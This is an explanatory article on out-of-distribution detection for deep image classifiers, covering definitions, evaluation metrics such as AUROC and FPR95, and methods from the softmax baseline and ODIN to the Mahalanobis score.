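# Out-of-distribution detection for deep image classifiers

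## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising which inputs to a deployed image classifier come from a different source than its training data. A classifier can only assign the classes it was trained on, so a network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will label a photograph of an apple as one of those ten. An OOD detector gives each image a score. If the score falls on the OOD side of a threshold, the surrounding system can discard the label or pass the image to a person.

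The term "out-of-distribution detection" dates from 2017, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). One of the survey's examples is a food classifier that receives selfies from its users. Papers usually motivate the work with self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) adds the example of a food-sorting line where foreign material can appear, some of it dangerous to people with allergies.

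### From image to label

An image enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Layer after layer transforms that grid, and what reaches the final layer is a vector of numbers, the features. In ResNet-50, a network that much of this research uses, the vector has 2,048 entries. The final layer computes one weighted sum of the features for each class, and these sums are the logits. With $h$ for the features, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ for the learned weights and offset of class $c$, the logit is

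$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c.$$

The softmax function then turns the logits of all $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}.$$

The classifier's label is the class with the largest $p_c$.

The classifier cannot answer "none of these". Its probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows, so the top class always has a probability of at least $1/K$. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) gives examples from a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball, and a fish from outside its classes as a hammerhead shark. Adding an "other" class helps only with the kinds of objects collected for it and, as Bendale and Boult point out, nobody can train on every possible unknown.

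The softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 6, 1 and 1 give the top class a probability of 98.7%. So do logits of 1, −4 and −4, although each is 5 lower. Because the exponential grows fast, a modest lead produces near-certainty. A lead of 2 over both other classes gives 79%, and a lead of 5 gives 98.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a small network trained on handwritten digits and measured an average top probability of 91%. Krumpl and colleagues still start from the same complaint about modern networks.

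### What counts as out-of-distribution

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes, one of which is dogs. For a classifier trained on it, a new photograph of a dog from the same source is in-distribution (ID). A photograph of an apple is a semantic shift, because apples are not one of the ten classes and every label the classifier can give is wrong. A blurred photograph of a dog is a covariate shift, because it looks unlike the training photographs but "dog" is still the right label. In most benchmarks, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means a semantic shift, although the term could cover both.

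Yang and colleagues describe a covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, $P(X)$, that leaves the labels alone, and a semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$, that also changes the images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that earlier papers, including theoretical ones, didn't define how far apart two sources must be for one to be OOD to the other. They proposed a definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the second version of a widely used benchmark suite. It requires that some region of possible inputs hold nearly all the probability of the OOD source and practically none of the ID source. Photographs of cars meet this requirement for a classifier of animals.

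For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a pickup truck is near-OOD. The training data has automobiles and trucks, but *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) notes that it has no class for pickups. A person might well accept "truck" as a correct label for one. A close-up of a house number is far-OOD because it contains no animal or vehicle and looks nothing like the training photographs.

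The boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD is a convention that has changed over time. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the suite, classed datasets with only a semantic shift as near-OOD and those that also had an obvious change in appearance as far-OOD. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR test sets by content, but they found ImageNet's 1,000 classes too varied for that and grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD on ImageNet therefore roughly means datasets that were hard for the detectors of 2023.

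What counts as OOD also differs in some applications. Yang and colleagues mention medical classifiers, whose designers may want to reject any image that deviates from the training data, including blurred ones. Vision-language models such as CLIP classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. Their training data is so broad that "unlike the training data" no longer describes the images a user wants to reject. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that researchers working with these models count an image as OOD when it belongs to none of the classes the user has named.

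### Neighbouring tasks

Anomaly detection looks for departures from a single notion of normal, such as a scratched part on an assembly line, without sorting the normal items into classes. Novelty detection looks for items from new classes, often to learn those classes later, and also doesn't sort the known items. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label known classes and reject unknown ones, which is nearly the definition of OOD detection. Misclassification detection predicts whether the classifier's label is wrong, whatever the cause, so it should flag an ordinary dog labeled "cat", while OOD detection should not.

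Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes anomaly detectors as training on normal samples only, whereas *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term for training sets that may contain some anomalies. Open-set recognition differed from OOD detection mostly in how researchers tested their methods. Open-set researchers split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers bring in a second dataset. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found a strong correlation between the results. Miyai and colleagues found no open-set paper using vision-language models at a top venue by June 2024, and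 they regard the two fields as merged.

### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. In Krumpl and colleagues' convention, the detector accepts an image as ID if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class. MSP is a post-hoc detector, meaning that it works on a trained classifier without retraining it. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) negates MSP so that a higher score means more OOD. The detector is the same, but anyone comparing two papers has to check whether higher scores indicate ID or OOD.

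The score ranks images, and a threshold $\lambda$ determines which ones are flagged as OOD. Nobody knows in advance which OOD images will arrive, so a common scheme uses only held-out ID images and sets $\lambda$ so that 95% of them pass. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a single threshold produces different false-alarm rates for different ID classes, so the overall rate changes with the mix of classes.

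### AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random ID image scores as more in-distribution than a random OOD image. Suppose three ID images score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two OOD images score 0.90 and 0.60. The ID image scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.70 against 0.90, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scoring would give 50% on average. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a scale on which 90% and above is excellent, but called the scale debatable and imprecise.

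FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. It describes performance at that threshold only, so it can be high even when AUROC is also high. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) tested ODIN, a softmax-based detector from 2017, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. With photographs of house numbers as the OOD images, ODIN had an AUROC of 89.9% but an FPR95 of 50.9%. With downsized ImageNet photographs, its FPR95 was 4.3%. A second detector did worse on the ImageNet photographs (14.1%) than on the house numbers (5.0%). Better detectors have appeared since, but a detector with an AUROC near 90% can still accept half the OOD images at this threshold.

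AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. If OOD images are treated as the positive class, recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the proportion of OOD images in the test set. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR about equal to that proportion. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tested with one OOD image for every five ID images, so random guessing would score about 17%. On CIFAR-10 their softmax baseline reached an AUROC of 89.3% and an AUPR of 59.2%. *What Information Matters?* (2026) favours AUPR when OOD inputs are rare, on the ground that AUROC can then look too optimistic.

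### Which class is positive

The meaning of terms such as "true positive" depends on which class is treated as positive, and papers differ on this. The choice affects AUPR and FPR95 but not AUROC.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) counts ID images as positive, which yields the FPR95 described above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich count OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that these are different metrics with the same name, and the gap between them can be very large. If a detector scores 90 of 100 OOD images below every ID image and the other 10 above every ID image, its FPR95 is 10% with ID as positive. With OOD as positive, the threshold has to rise above all the ID images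 to catch the 95th OOD image, so the FPR95 is 100%.

Papers still disagree on how to define FPR95. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) describes papers that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without explanation. In May 2026, *What Information Matters?* defined FPR95 as the rate at which ID samples are mistaken for OOD, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, from the same month, defined it as the rate at which OOD samples are mistaken for ID.

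Some papers report the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate instead of FPR95. With ID as the positive class, this is the share of OOD images that the detector rejects, and it equals one minus FPR95. For example, *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports a true negative rate of 89.6% for its method on one pair of datasets, which is equivalent to an FPR95 of 10.4%.

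### How many alarms are right

An operator will want to know how often an alarm is correct, which neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures. This depends on the share of incoming images that are OOD, which Krumpl and colleagues treat as unknown in their problem statement. If 100 of 10,000 images are OOD, a detector that catches 80% of the OOD images and wrongly flags 5% of the ID images raises 80 true alarms and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so about 14% of its 575 alarms are correct.

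In general, with $\pi$ for the share of OOD images, $d$ for the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ for the share of ID images it flags,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If 10% of the images were OOD, 64% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 94% in a test set where half were OOD. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the formula to detectors of AI-generated images. At a prevalence of 1%, an ensemble of detectors had a precision of 13%, while a single detector with about a ninth of the ensemble's false-alarm rate had a precision of 57%.

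The usual threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so it rejects the other 5% by construction. At this threshold, even a detector with a perfect FPR95 of 0% would raise 495 false alarms in the example while catching all 100 OOD images, so only 17% of its alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right while the detector catches 80 OOD images, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. *Class-wise Thresholding* gives an example in which a changed mix of classes causes a deviation of about one percentage point. An increase of that size here would add 99 false alarms, compared with 80 true ones.

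Of the 9,425 images that pass, 20 are OOD, so the detector has cut the OOD share from 1% to 0.2%. Whether that is worth 495 needless checks depends on how much work a check takes and how much harm a missed image can cause.

### Families of detectors

Detectors differ mainly in what information they use. Krumpl and colleagues sort 21 post-hoc detectors by whether they use the classifier's outputs, its features, both, its earlier layers or its gradients. Other methods need more than a trained classifier. Some fit a separate model to estimate how probable an image is, and others, such as the Outlier Exposure method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, also train the classifier on a collection of outlier images.

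| Family | What it reads | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | Logits or softmax probabilities | MSP | A trained classifier |
| Feature scores | The features just before the final layer | Mahalanobis score, a distance to the nearest class mean | A trained classifier and its training images |
| Density models | The image itself | Likelihood of the image under a generative model | A generative model trained on ID images |
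| Training with outliers | Usually the outputs of the retrained classifier | Outlier Exposure | Extra outlier images and further training |

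## Up to 2017: older novelty detection, the softmax baseline and ODIN

Classifiers that may decline to answer are much older than deep learning. In 1957 C.-K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, a right label has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a loss of $r$. If the most probable class has probability $p$, giving its label has an expected loss of $1-p$, so rejection is better whenever $p < 1-r$. With $r = 0.1$, the classifier rejects every input whose top class has a probability below 90%.

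Chow assumed that the list of classes was complete and the probabilities were correct. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates ambiguity rejection, for inputs in regions where the right label is uncertain, from novelty rejection, for inputs in regions with little or no training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguity well, but in a region without training data, a classifier has no data to estimate the probabilities the rule needs.

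Density-based methods estimate how densely the training data covers each part of the input space and flag inputs from sparse parts as novel. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of network errors and studied how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the output. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (1994), Roberts and Tarassenko modelled the distribution of "normal" medical signals as a sum of Gaussian densities. They added a Gaussian during training whenever a data point fell beyond a threshold, then used the same threshold to flag novel points in new data. They applied the method to finding epileptic seizures in a recording.

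Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, argued that estimating the full density of the data is more work than novelty detection requires. Their method, now called the one-class support vector machine, finds only a region that contains most of the data. It fits a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside. The user picks a number $\nu$ between 0 and 1, which sets the probability that a new point from the same source falls outside. Setting $\nu$ to 0.05 gives the same false-alarm rate as the usual threshold in OOD detection today.

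These methods worked on short lists of measurements, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. In 2017, Liang and colleagues wrote that density estimation, nearest neighbours and clustering were known to be unreliable in spaces with that many dimensions.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult published OpenMax in 2015, and Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) credit it in *MetaMax* as the first open-set method based on a deep network. Bendale and Boult were responding to "fooling" images, which an algorithm alters until a network labels them with near-certainty, although a person sees nothing in them that matches the label. A threshold on the top probability can't reject these images because their top probability is near 100%.

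OpenMax also uses the logits of the other classes. A real photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for great white sharks and whales too, but a fooling image usually raises the hammerhead logit without the rest of that pattern. For each class, OpenMax averages the logits over the training images that the network labels correctly and measures each image's distance from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances.

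For a new image, OpenMax uses these curves to estimate how much of an outlier the image is for each of its top ten classes, and lowers those classes' logits accordingly. The sum of the amounts removed becomes the logit of an extra class, "unknown". OpenMax then applies a softmax over all 1,001 classes and rejects the image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is too low.

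Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, with 50,000 ordinary images, 15,000 images from classes outside its training set and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 correctly than a softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. They expected it to miss an unknown class that closely resembles a known one, such as another kind of shark, because the logits would look nearly normal. They also suggested choosing its settings using a sample of open-set images, and critics later objected to the same practice in ODIN. MetaMax, by Lyu and colleagues, models the logits directly instead of using class averages and distances. It outperformed OpenMax in their tests.

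### Why the question returned in 2016

By 2016 deep networks were good enough for products, and their failures on unfamiliar input had become a safety concern. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed robustness to a change of distribution among five research problems. They wanted a model in a new setting to often perform well, and to recognise when it performs badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Their examples include a speech recogniser that confidently mistranscribes noisy audio, and a medical classifier so sure of a wrong diagnosis that nobody reviews the case. They also warned that a safety check that itself relies on a trained model can fail silently.

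Most of the remedies they surveyed came from statistics and required strong assumptions, for example that only the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays fixed. Nobody can test that assumption without labels from the new setting. As a trial project, they proposed a speech system with well-calibrated confidence on noisy and accented speech.

Later that year, Hendrycks and Gimpel made the problem easy to study for anyone with a trained classifier and a second dataset. They used existing public datasets, since any of these can serve as the OOD test for a classifier trained on a different one. They tested a classifier of the handwritten digits in MNIST on typeface letters (notMNIST) and handwritten characters from other alphabets (Omniglot), and they tested classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on pictures of scenes from the SUN collection. They set AUROC and AUPR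 as the metrics and advised later researchers to compare a new detector with the softmax score of their own classifier instead of with the figures in the 2016 paper.

### The softmax baseline

Their detector was MSP,

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c\, p_c(x),$$

which is the quantity that Chow's rule compares with a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it for misclassification detection as well as OOD detection. The table gives a selection of their results, along with the mean top probability that the classifier gave to the errors or the OOD images.

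| Classifier | What MSP had to find | AUROC | Mean top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Its own errors | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | Its own errors | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Its own errors | 87% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | notMNIST letters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |

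Taken as a statement of confidence, the last column is terrible. The CIFAR-100 classifier, with 100 classes to choose from, averaged 77% on noise.

The AUROC column is much better because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A noise image scored at 91% doesn't lower it if real digits score higher still, and they usually do. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured a mean top probability of 99.1% on MNIST test images with their own network. A threshold on the top probability can therefore be useful even though the probability itself is inaccurate, because thresholding depends only on how the images are ranked.

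The AUROCs for detecting errors look more impressive than the AUPRs. The classifier got only 1.7% of the MNIST test images wrong, and MSP detected these errors with an AUPR of 48%. That is far better than a random detector's 1.7%, but many of the digits MSP flagged had been classified correctly.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments outside vision also exposed a weakness in MSP. They trained a network to tag parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested it on text from weblogs. The AUROC was 61%, and the mean top probability on the weblogs was 93%. In another test, they added background noise to speech recordings, which raised the error rate of a network that classifies speech sounds only from 29.7% to 30.4%. MSP averaged an AUROC of only 80% on this network, because a shift that barely affects the classification also barely changes the top probability. Whether a detector should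 flag such inputs depends on what its operator wants, but Hendrycks and Gimpel thought that detecting them could matter in practice.

They also beat the baseline by attaching a decoder that reconstructs the input from the network's internal representation and training a small extra network to tell clean examples from artificially distorted ones. This "abnormality module" raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97% on the speech task and from 93% to 100% on MNIST. Unlike MSP, which needs only the trained classifier, the module required additional training and distorted examples.

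### Why a network can be confident far from its training data

Hendrycks and Gimpel blamed the exponential in the softmax. Hein and colleagues found a further cause in the layers below it. Many networks pass their intermediate values through the ReLU function, $\max(0, t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs, convolutions and pooling is piecewise linear. It divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit has the form

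$$z_c(x) = v_c \cdot x + a_c$$

with a fixed vector $v_c$ and a fixed constant $a_c$.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing factor $\alpha$. The input moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it later, and there are only finitely many of them. Past some value of $\alpha$, the line therefore stays in a single region forever. There, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

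$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j),$$

and for the leading class $k$ this gap grows without limit. The softmax probability of class $k$ then tends to 1. With two classes, equal constants and $(v_k - v_j)\cdot x = 0.2$, the top probability is 55% at $\alpha = 1$, 88% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 50$. Hein and colleagues proved this for almost every starting input, on the condition that no two classes share the same $v$ in a region. They considered it hardly imaginable that ordinary training would violate the condition.

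Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink toward zero with distance from the training points. As an input moves away from all of these points, every logit approaches zero, and the probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$. Hein and colleagues proved this too, and regarded a comparable guarantee for ordinary neural networks as an important open problem.

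The theorem requires unbounded input values, but pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues tested the construction on real networks. They multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until the top probability reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 1.5 for MNIST. They then clipped the values to the permitted range. The resulting images were valid, though strange, and on each of four datasets at least 98.7% of them still had a top probability above 95%.

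The theorem does not fully explain the failures on ordinary photographs. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier gave an average top probability of 80% to photographs of house numbers and 76% to images from CIFAR-100, compared with 95% for its own test images. All of these images are within the normal pixel range, where the theorem guarantees neither high nor low confidence.

### ODIN, step by step

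ODIN (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) keeps the trained network and still thresholds the top probability, but computes that probability using a temperature and a slightly changed image.

#### Temperature

ODIN divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$S(x;T) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}}.$$

With $T = 1$, this score is MSP. Liang and colleagues mostly used $T = 1000$. Dividing by $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so the predicted label stays the same, but it can change how the images are ranked by score.

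Suppose a classifier with four classes is given an image of a dog and produces logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat, and 0 for both car and truck. An OOD image produces 8, 4, 4 and 4. At $T = 1$ the dog scores 88.1% and the OOD image 94.8%, so the OOD image wrongly ranks higher. The dog's score is lower because the logit for cat is close to the logit for dog, and the large lead over car and truck barely affects the score. At $T = 1000$ the dog scores 25.14% and the OOD image 25.08%. These scores are useless as probabilities, but they rank the dog above the OOD image.

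A Taylor expansion shows why. Let $U_1$ be the average gap between the top logit and the others, and $U_2$ the average squared gap. For large $T$,

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}.$$

The score rises with $U_1$ and falls with $U_2$. The dog's $U_1$ is 7.3, compared with 4 for the OOD image, which favours the dog, but its $U_2$ is 68, compared with 16, which counts against it. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. ID images tend to have a larger average gap ($U_1$) and, among images with the same average gap, a larger squared gap ($U_2$), because a class usually resembles some classes closely and many others only distantly. A high temperature shrinks the $U_2$ term, so the score ranks images by $U_1$. Beyond about $T = 100$, the $U_2$ term is already so small that raising the temperature further brings little benefit.

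Salehi and colleagues describe this as a return from the softmax to the space of the logits. They also distinguish it from calibration, which uses a much milder temperature to make probabilities match accuracy. The return is only partial, because $U_1$ still consists of differences between logits, whereas the later maximum-logit and energy scores also respond to the logits' overall level.

Temperature scaling cannot fix the overconfidence of ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues note that the gap between logits grows without limit as the input is multiplied by a growing $\alpha$. Temperature only divides this gap by a fixed $T$, so a large enough $\alpha$ always produces high confidence.

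#### A small change to the image

ODIN then moves every pixel value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction raises the top probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how the score responds to each pixel and is computed by backpropagation, which is also used in training. Liang and colleagues borrowed the idea from adversarial examples, in which an attacker changes pixels slightly to lower the probability of the true class. ODIN instead changes pixels to raise the probability of the class the network already predicts, so it needs no true label.

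Raising every image's score would be pointless if all scores rose equally. To a first approximation, however,

$$\log S(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \log S(x;T) \rVert_1,$$

where the last factor adds up the sizes of the gradient over all pixels. Liang and colleagues measured this sum and found it larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most OOD images, even when they compared images with equal scores. An ID image and an OOD image that start level therefore end up apart. This is an observation about trained networks, with no proof that it must hold. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

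#### The threshold and the results

The altered image goes through the network, and ODIN accepts the input if $S(\tilde{x};T)$ exceeds the usual threshold. An accepted input gets its label from the unaltered image, so classification accuracy is unaffected. ODIN requires one backward pass and a second forward pass per image.

These are some of Liang and colleagues' results for a DenseNet, a standard image classifier. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and LSUN is a collection of scene images.

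| ID | OOD | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% | 83.0% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 83.3% | 44.0% | 70.6% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% | 76.1% | 76.7% |

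ODIN became famous for the results in the first three rows, but its gains depend on the network. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced the FPR95 for cropped Tiny ImageNet only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

ODIN helps little in the last two rows, where both datasets contain similar thumbnails of objects. Liang and colleagues also trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD images. ODIN lowered the FPR95 from 84.1% to 81.1%. The best settings were $T = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0002$, the smallest nonzero value they tried. With these settings, ODIN is nearly the same as the softmax baseline. As an example of why the task is hard, they show a red pepper, from a held-out class, that produced nearly the same outputs as an apple.

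Some of the images ODIN rejects are in-distribution but hard to classify. When Liang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, the DenseNet labelled up to 98.5% of the accepted images correctly, but only about 82% of the rejected ones.

### The objection to ODIN's tuning

For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues chose the $T$ and $\varepsilon$ that gave the lowest FPR95 on 1,000 of its images, then tested on the rest. ODIN was therefore tuned on examples of the OOD images it had to detect, which nobody deploying a classifier has. This also favoured ODIN in the comparison with the MSP baseline, which has no settings to tune.

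Liang and colleagues had anticipated part of this. In an appendix, they tuned ODIN on one OOD dataset and tested it on others. With the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet was 7.5% whether they tuned on that same dataset or on Gaussian noise. It rose to 14.9% when they tuned on cropped LSUN images, still far below MSP's 40.7%. They concluded that the choice of tuning images appears unimportant. That is fair for these datasets, but they tested only CIFAR-10 classifiers and OOD sets that ODIN already handled well.

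Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, reran ODIN without using OOD images to tune it. They fixed $T$ at 1,000, tried six values of $\varepsilon$ and kept the one that gave the highest average score on held-out ID images. On CIFAR-10, ODIN's advantage over MSP nearly vanished, and its AUROC was lower than MSP's on five of eight OOD datasets. On CIFAR-100, ODIN still beat MSP on all eight.

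They also proposed a new classifier. An ordinary softmax, they argue, gives the probability of a class on the assumption that the image is in-distribution. Writing $d_{\text{in}}$ for that assumption,

$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}.$$

If an OOD image has only a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being both in-distribution and a dog, the classifier reports 0.09/0.10, or 90%, for "dog". The two small probabilities would have indicated that the image is OOD, but the classifier reports only their ratio.

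Hsu and colleagues built this division into the network. Two branches read the features. One computes a value $h_c(x)$ for each class, and the other computes a single number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1. The logit is their ratio,

$$z_c(x) = \frac{h_c(x)}{g(x)}.$$

In the version that performed best, $h_c$ is the cosine of the angle between the features and a learned vector for class $c$, and $g$ acts as a temperature that the network sets separately for each image. Training uses the normal loss and only ID images. At test time, the detector discards $g$ and uses the largest $h_c$ as its score. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing forces $h$ and $g$ to match the two probabilities in the formula. They justify the method by a tendency in the training loss and by the results.

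The table compares FPR95 on a DenseNet. Hsu and colleagues copied the figures for tuned ODIN from an earlier paper that used the same kind of network, which may be why untuned ODIN sometimes does better than the tuned version.

| ID | OOD | MSP | ODIN, no OOD images | ODIN, tuned on OOD images | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 52.6% | 48.1% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
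| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 59.5% | 51.3% | 13.8% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 77.7% | 40.6% | 57.4% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.1% | 64.7% | 29.4% | 23.0% |

Generalized ODIN matched or beat the tuned detectors in many comparisons, including some with the 2018 Mahalanobis score. Its new structure requires retraining the classifier, so it loses ODIN's main convenience, which is that it works on an already trained classifier. On CIFAR-100, the new structure also lowered the DenseNet's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.9%.

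Hsu and colleagues then ran a harder test on DomainNet, a collection that shows the same 345 classes as photographs, sketches and quick doodles. They trained a classifier on photographs of about half the classes. On photographs of the other classes, a purely semantic shift, plain MSP had the best AUROC at 75.1%, against 69.9% for ODIN without OOD tuning and 69.8% for Generalized ODIN. All three accepted about 85% of these photographs at the usual threshold. On doodles of the known classes, a covariate shift, MSP reached 78.8%, ODIN 96.4% and Generalized ODIN 96.9%. Both versions of ODIN were far better at flagging doodles of known classes, which the classifier could still label correctly, than photographs of unknown classes, which it could only mislabel.

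## 2018: the Mahalanobis score

MSP and ODIN both start from the logits and use only the differences between them. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Kimin Lee and colleagues used the features, one step before the logits, and returned to the older idea of modelling where the training data lies. Density estimation was unreliable on thousands of raw pixel values, but a trained network has fewer features, and they already group images by class. They fitted a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, to the features of each class. They then scored a new image by the Mahalanobis distance from its features to the nearest class mean, which measures distance relative to how widely the training features spread.

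### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

Suppose that the features $h$ of images from class $c$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$, and that all classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. The density of class $c$ at $h$ is then

$$p(h \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)\Big),$$

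where $Z$ depends only on $\Sigma$ and is therefore the same for every class. Bayes' rule converts these densities into class probabilities. With $\beta_c$ for the share of images that belong to class $c$,

$$P(c \mid h) = \frac{\beta_c\, p(h \mid c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, p(h \mid k)}.$$

Multiplying out the exponent gives three terms:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h \;+\; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} h \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c.$$

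The quadratic term, $-\tfrac{1}{2} h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$, does not depend on the class. It puts the same factor into the numerator and into every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and so does $Z$. This leaves

$$P(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot h + b_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \beta_c,$$

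which is an ordinary softmax over logits. The shared covariance is essential here. If each class had its own matrix, the quadratic terms would differ and would not cancel.

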